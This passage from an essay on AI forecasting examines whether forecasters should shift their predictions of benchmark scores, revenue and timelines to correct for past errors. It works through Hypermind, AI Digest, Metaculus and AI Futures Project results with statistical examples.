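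Graders can also mistake a most likely outcome for a median. *AI 2027* described the course of events that its writers thought most likely, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a year later than the scenario's date. Suppose a forecaster's median wait for a milestone is 4 years, with a long tail of late dates (the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6). The most likely wait is then 2.8 years, and the milestone has a 73% chance of taking longer. If it takes exactly 4 years, the forecaster's median was perfect, but anyone who grades the 2.8-year scenario will report that progress went at 70% of the predicted pace.

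That is close to what the AI Futures Project found. Its February grading put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90% in August. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the August grading dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been much too high. Scenario writers can reasonably use this kind of grading to check whether events are on course, but a pace below 100% doesn't establish that the writers were too optimistic.

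### Reasons to shift forecasts

The case for correcting is that some forecasters have repeatedly made the same mistake. Hypermind's crowd underestimated the best MMLU score in 2022, and in 2023 the result was again far above the range it thought plausible. Adding the 2022 miss, measured in log-odds, to the 2023 forecast would have raised it from 72.5% to 80%. The result was 86.4%, so the correction would have removed more than half the error.

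People learn from records of past errors. During the XPT, a participant cited the crowd's miss on MATH as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", according to *AI forecasting two years in*. The participants raised their forecasts for 2024 but still underestimated progress.

Company leaders' forecasts have to be corrected in the opposite direction from those of Hypermind's crowd, so no single shift can suit both. Todd's rule, which gives leaders up to three times as long as they predicted, comes from 18 months of predictions about language models and works badly elsewhere. In 2015 Elon Musk promised full autonomy in about two years. Tripling that gives 2021, when Tesla's cars still needed a supervising driver. The rule would also have made Demis Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium problems less accurate, because it was nearly right as it stood.

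### Reasons not to

Forecasters may already have corrected for past errors. Jacob Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022, just after seeing how badly the crowd had done, and gave a median of 73% for MATH in 2023. Adding the previous year's miss would have raised his forecast to 95%. The result was 69.6%, so the adjustment would have increased the error from 3 points to 25. Forecasts should already account for errors that everyone can foresee, which is also the reasoning behind the test for predictable movement in AI timelines.

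Cotra's results for 2025 illustrate how far some people had adjusted. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. She reported in Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Epoch AI still lists her as third among the survey's 421 respondents, so her forecasts were good despite erring on the high side. The AI Futures Project's staff also placed well, and their worst errors were also overestimates.

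Cotra had the opposite problem with revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach an annual rate of $17 billion, and they reached about $30.5 billion. She had multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure, which she gives as about $4.5 billion, by the growth she expected. Applying the same growth to the corrected $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, still too low but by much less. Correcting her revenue forecasts by the full size of the original miss would therefore mostly correct for the outdated starting figure.

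Correcting for the last error would also sometimes have made the next forecast worse. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak, inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who corrected for this would have lowered her forecasts just before the Hypermind contest opened, and so would have done even worse on MATH than the crowd. Likewise, Cotra's review of 2025 gave her a reason to be more cautious about benchmarks in 2026, but they rose faster that year than she predicted.

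Shifting dates has a similar record. In March 2023, Levermore found that moving researchers' 2016 forecasts earlier by a factor of 1.5 worsened their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, more than moving them later did. AI has since reached mathematical milestones that the researchers had forecast for the 2050s and 2060s, so moving the forecasts earlier would look better today on those questions, though not on those about video games.

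### A correction tried on 2025

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 allow a simple test of correcting for past errors. In 2022 the Hypermind crowd's forecasts were too low by 1.94 in log-odds on MATH and 0.44 on MMLU, an average of 1.19. Adding that average to the log-odds of each AI Digest median would have raised the FrontierMath forecast, for example, from 40% (log-odds of −0.41) to 69% (log-odds of 0.79).

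The crowd's errors on the contest's other two benchmarks were much smaller and went in opposite directions. Averaging all four errors gives a correction of only 0.58, and the table also shows results with that correction.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected by 1.19 (MATH and MMLU) | Corrected by 0.58 (all four) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 93% | 80.9% |
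| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 74% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 73% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 54% | 40.7% |
| Average error | 10 points | 14 points | 8 points | |

The larger correction improves two forecasts and worsens two, raising the average error from about 10 points to 14. The Cybench forecast improves most, from 20 points too low to 2 points too high, while the OSWorld forecast improves only slightly. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was already too high, and the correction doubles its error. The FrontierMath forecast goes from nearly exact to 28 points too high.

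The smaller correction reduces the average error to about 8 points, so whether correcting helps depends on which of the 2022 misses go into the average. Someone thinking about language models would naturally choose MATH and MMLU, which are also the two that people remember because the misses were large. The result also depends on the 2025 questions. The original FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, and without that question even the larger correction would have helped, cutting the average error on the other three from 13 points to 9.

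Two misses as different as 1.94 and 0.44 hardly limit what the crowd's underlying bias might have been. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives a range from about −8 to +11, which covers almost any forecast anyone could make. The forecasters also differed. A paid crowd made the 2022 forecasts before chain-of-thought prompting was common, while most of the 2025 respondents followed AI closely and had seen three years of surprises. The test does rule out the idea that a shift large enough to repair the 2022 forecasts could safely be added to anyone's forecast in any year, but it doesn't show whether a modest shift helps.

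### The misses of 2026

The same correction looks much better on forecasts for 2026. Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by the end of the year. Adding 1.19 to the log-odds raises that to 93%, and AI had reached 94% by September. Todd's forecast of 32% would have become 61%, which is much closer but still far too low.

By early May, AI had nearly reached the 80% time horizon that LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest time horizon when it opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

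Looking at the trend would have helped those panelists more than correcting for past errors. If the 80% horizon doubled every 110 days, about the rate METR later reported for the 50% horizon, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The panelists had apparently either expected progress to slow sharply or not allowed for a new model that would arrive before they finished answering.

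For anyone forecasting 2027, these misses deserve more weight than those of 2022 because they are recent and come from well-informed people. But they are less numerous than they look, because the FrontierMath and time-horizon results depended on many of the same advances, and people write about the forecasts that failed most dramatically. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, three fell within his stated ranges. One of those three, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annual revenue rate at the end of 2026, may even have been too optimistic.

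AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and the forecasts come due on 31 December. The results will allow a fairer comparison than the one between 2022 and 2025, because they will add a second year of data from roughly the same kind of people. If respondents who had just learned that they were about right on benchmarks still forecast much too low, that will be evidence that even well-informed forecasters need to raise their forecasts.

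### Wider ranges and smaller corrections

A forecaster who is unsure of the direction of her next error can widen her range instead of moving its centre. The log score penalises excess width fairly lightly. If her errors follow a bell curve and her median is unbiased, she loses an average of 0.32 points per question when her range is twice as wide as it should be, compared with 0.81 when it is half as wide as it should be.

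Not every forecast needs correcting for past errors. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' 80% ranges for AI benchmarks were about as wide as they should have been. The result fell within the range for 86% of respondents on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath, and an average of 81% across all five benchmarks. The share was only 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern about AI. In the Metaculus tournament, when forecasts were too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Forecasters there needed to give much more probability to low outcomes.

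That tournament is also the best argument for correcting by type of question. Moving all its forecasts towards faster progress would have made the benchmark forecasts more accurate, but it would have worsened the forecasts for computing power and research papers, which were already too high. Choosing the types after seeing the errors is risky. Raising forecasts for tasks a computer can check sounds sensible after FrontierMath in 2026, but it would have made the forecast for SWE-bench Verified worse in 2025. A forecaster should write down the categories and the size of each correction before the next results arrive.

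The correction should also be smaller when it rests on few cases. Statisticians do this by multiplying the average past error by *v*/(*v* + *s*²/*n*), where *v* is the variance of crowds' true biases, *s*² is the variance of the observed errors and *n* is their number. For the two misses of 2022, *s*²/*n* is 0.56. If a forecaster thinks true biases are typically about 0.5 in log-odds, *v* is 0.25 and the multiplier is 0.31, which shrinks the correction from 1.19 to 0.37. This smaller correction would have lowered the average error of the 2025 medians from 10 points to just under 9. The choice of 0.5 is a guess, and a forecaster who had seen only MATH in 2022 might have picked a larger number.

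The AI Futures Project's forecasters have used their own record cautiously. In August 2026 Kokotajlo calculated that full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. He gave this method little weight, and it moved his forecast only a month earlier. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast later. The group's 2025 model had given a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he was glad he had used 2030 instead. He added less time than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.
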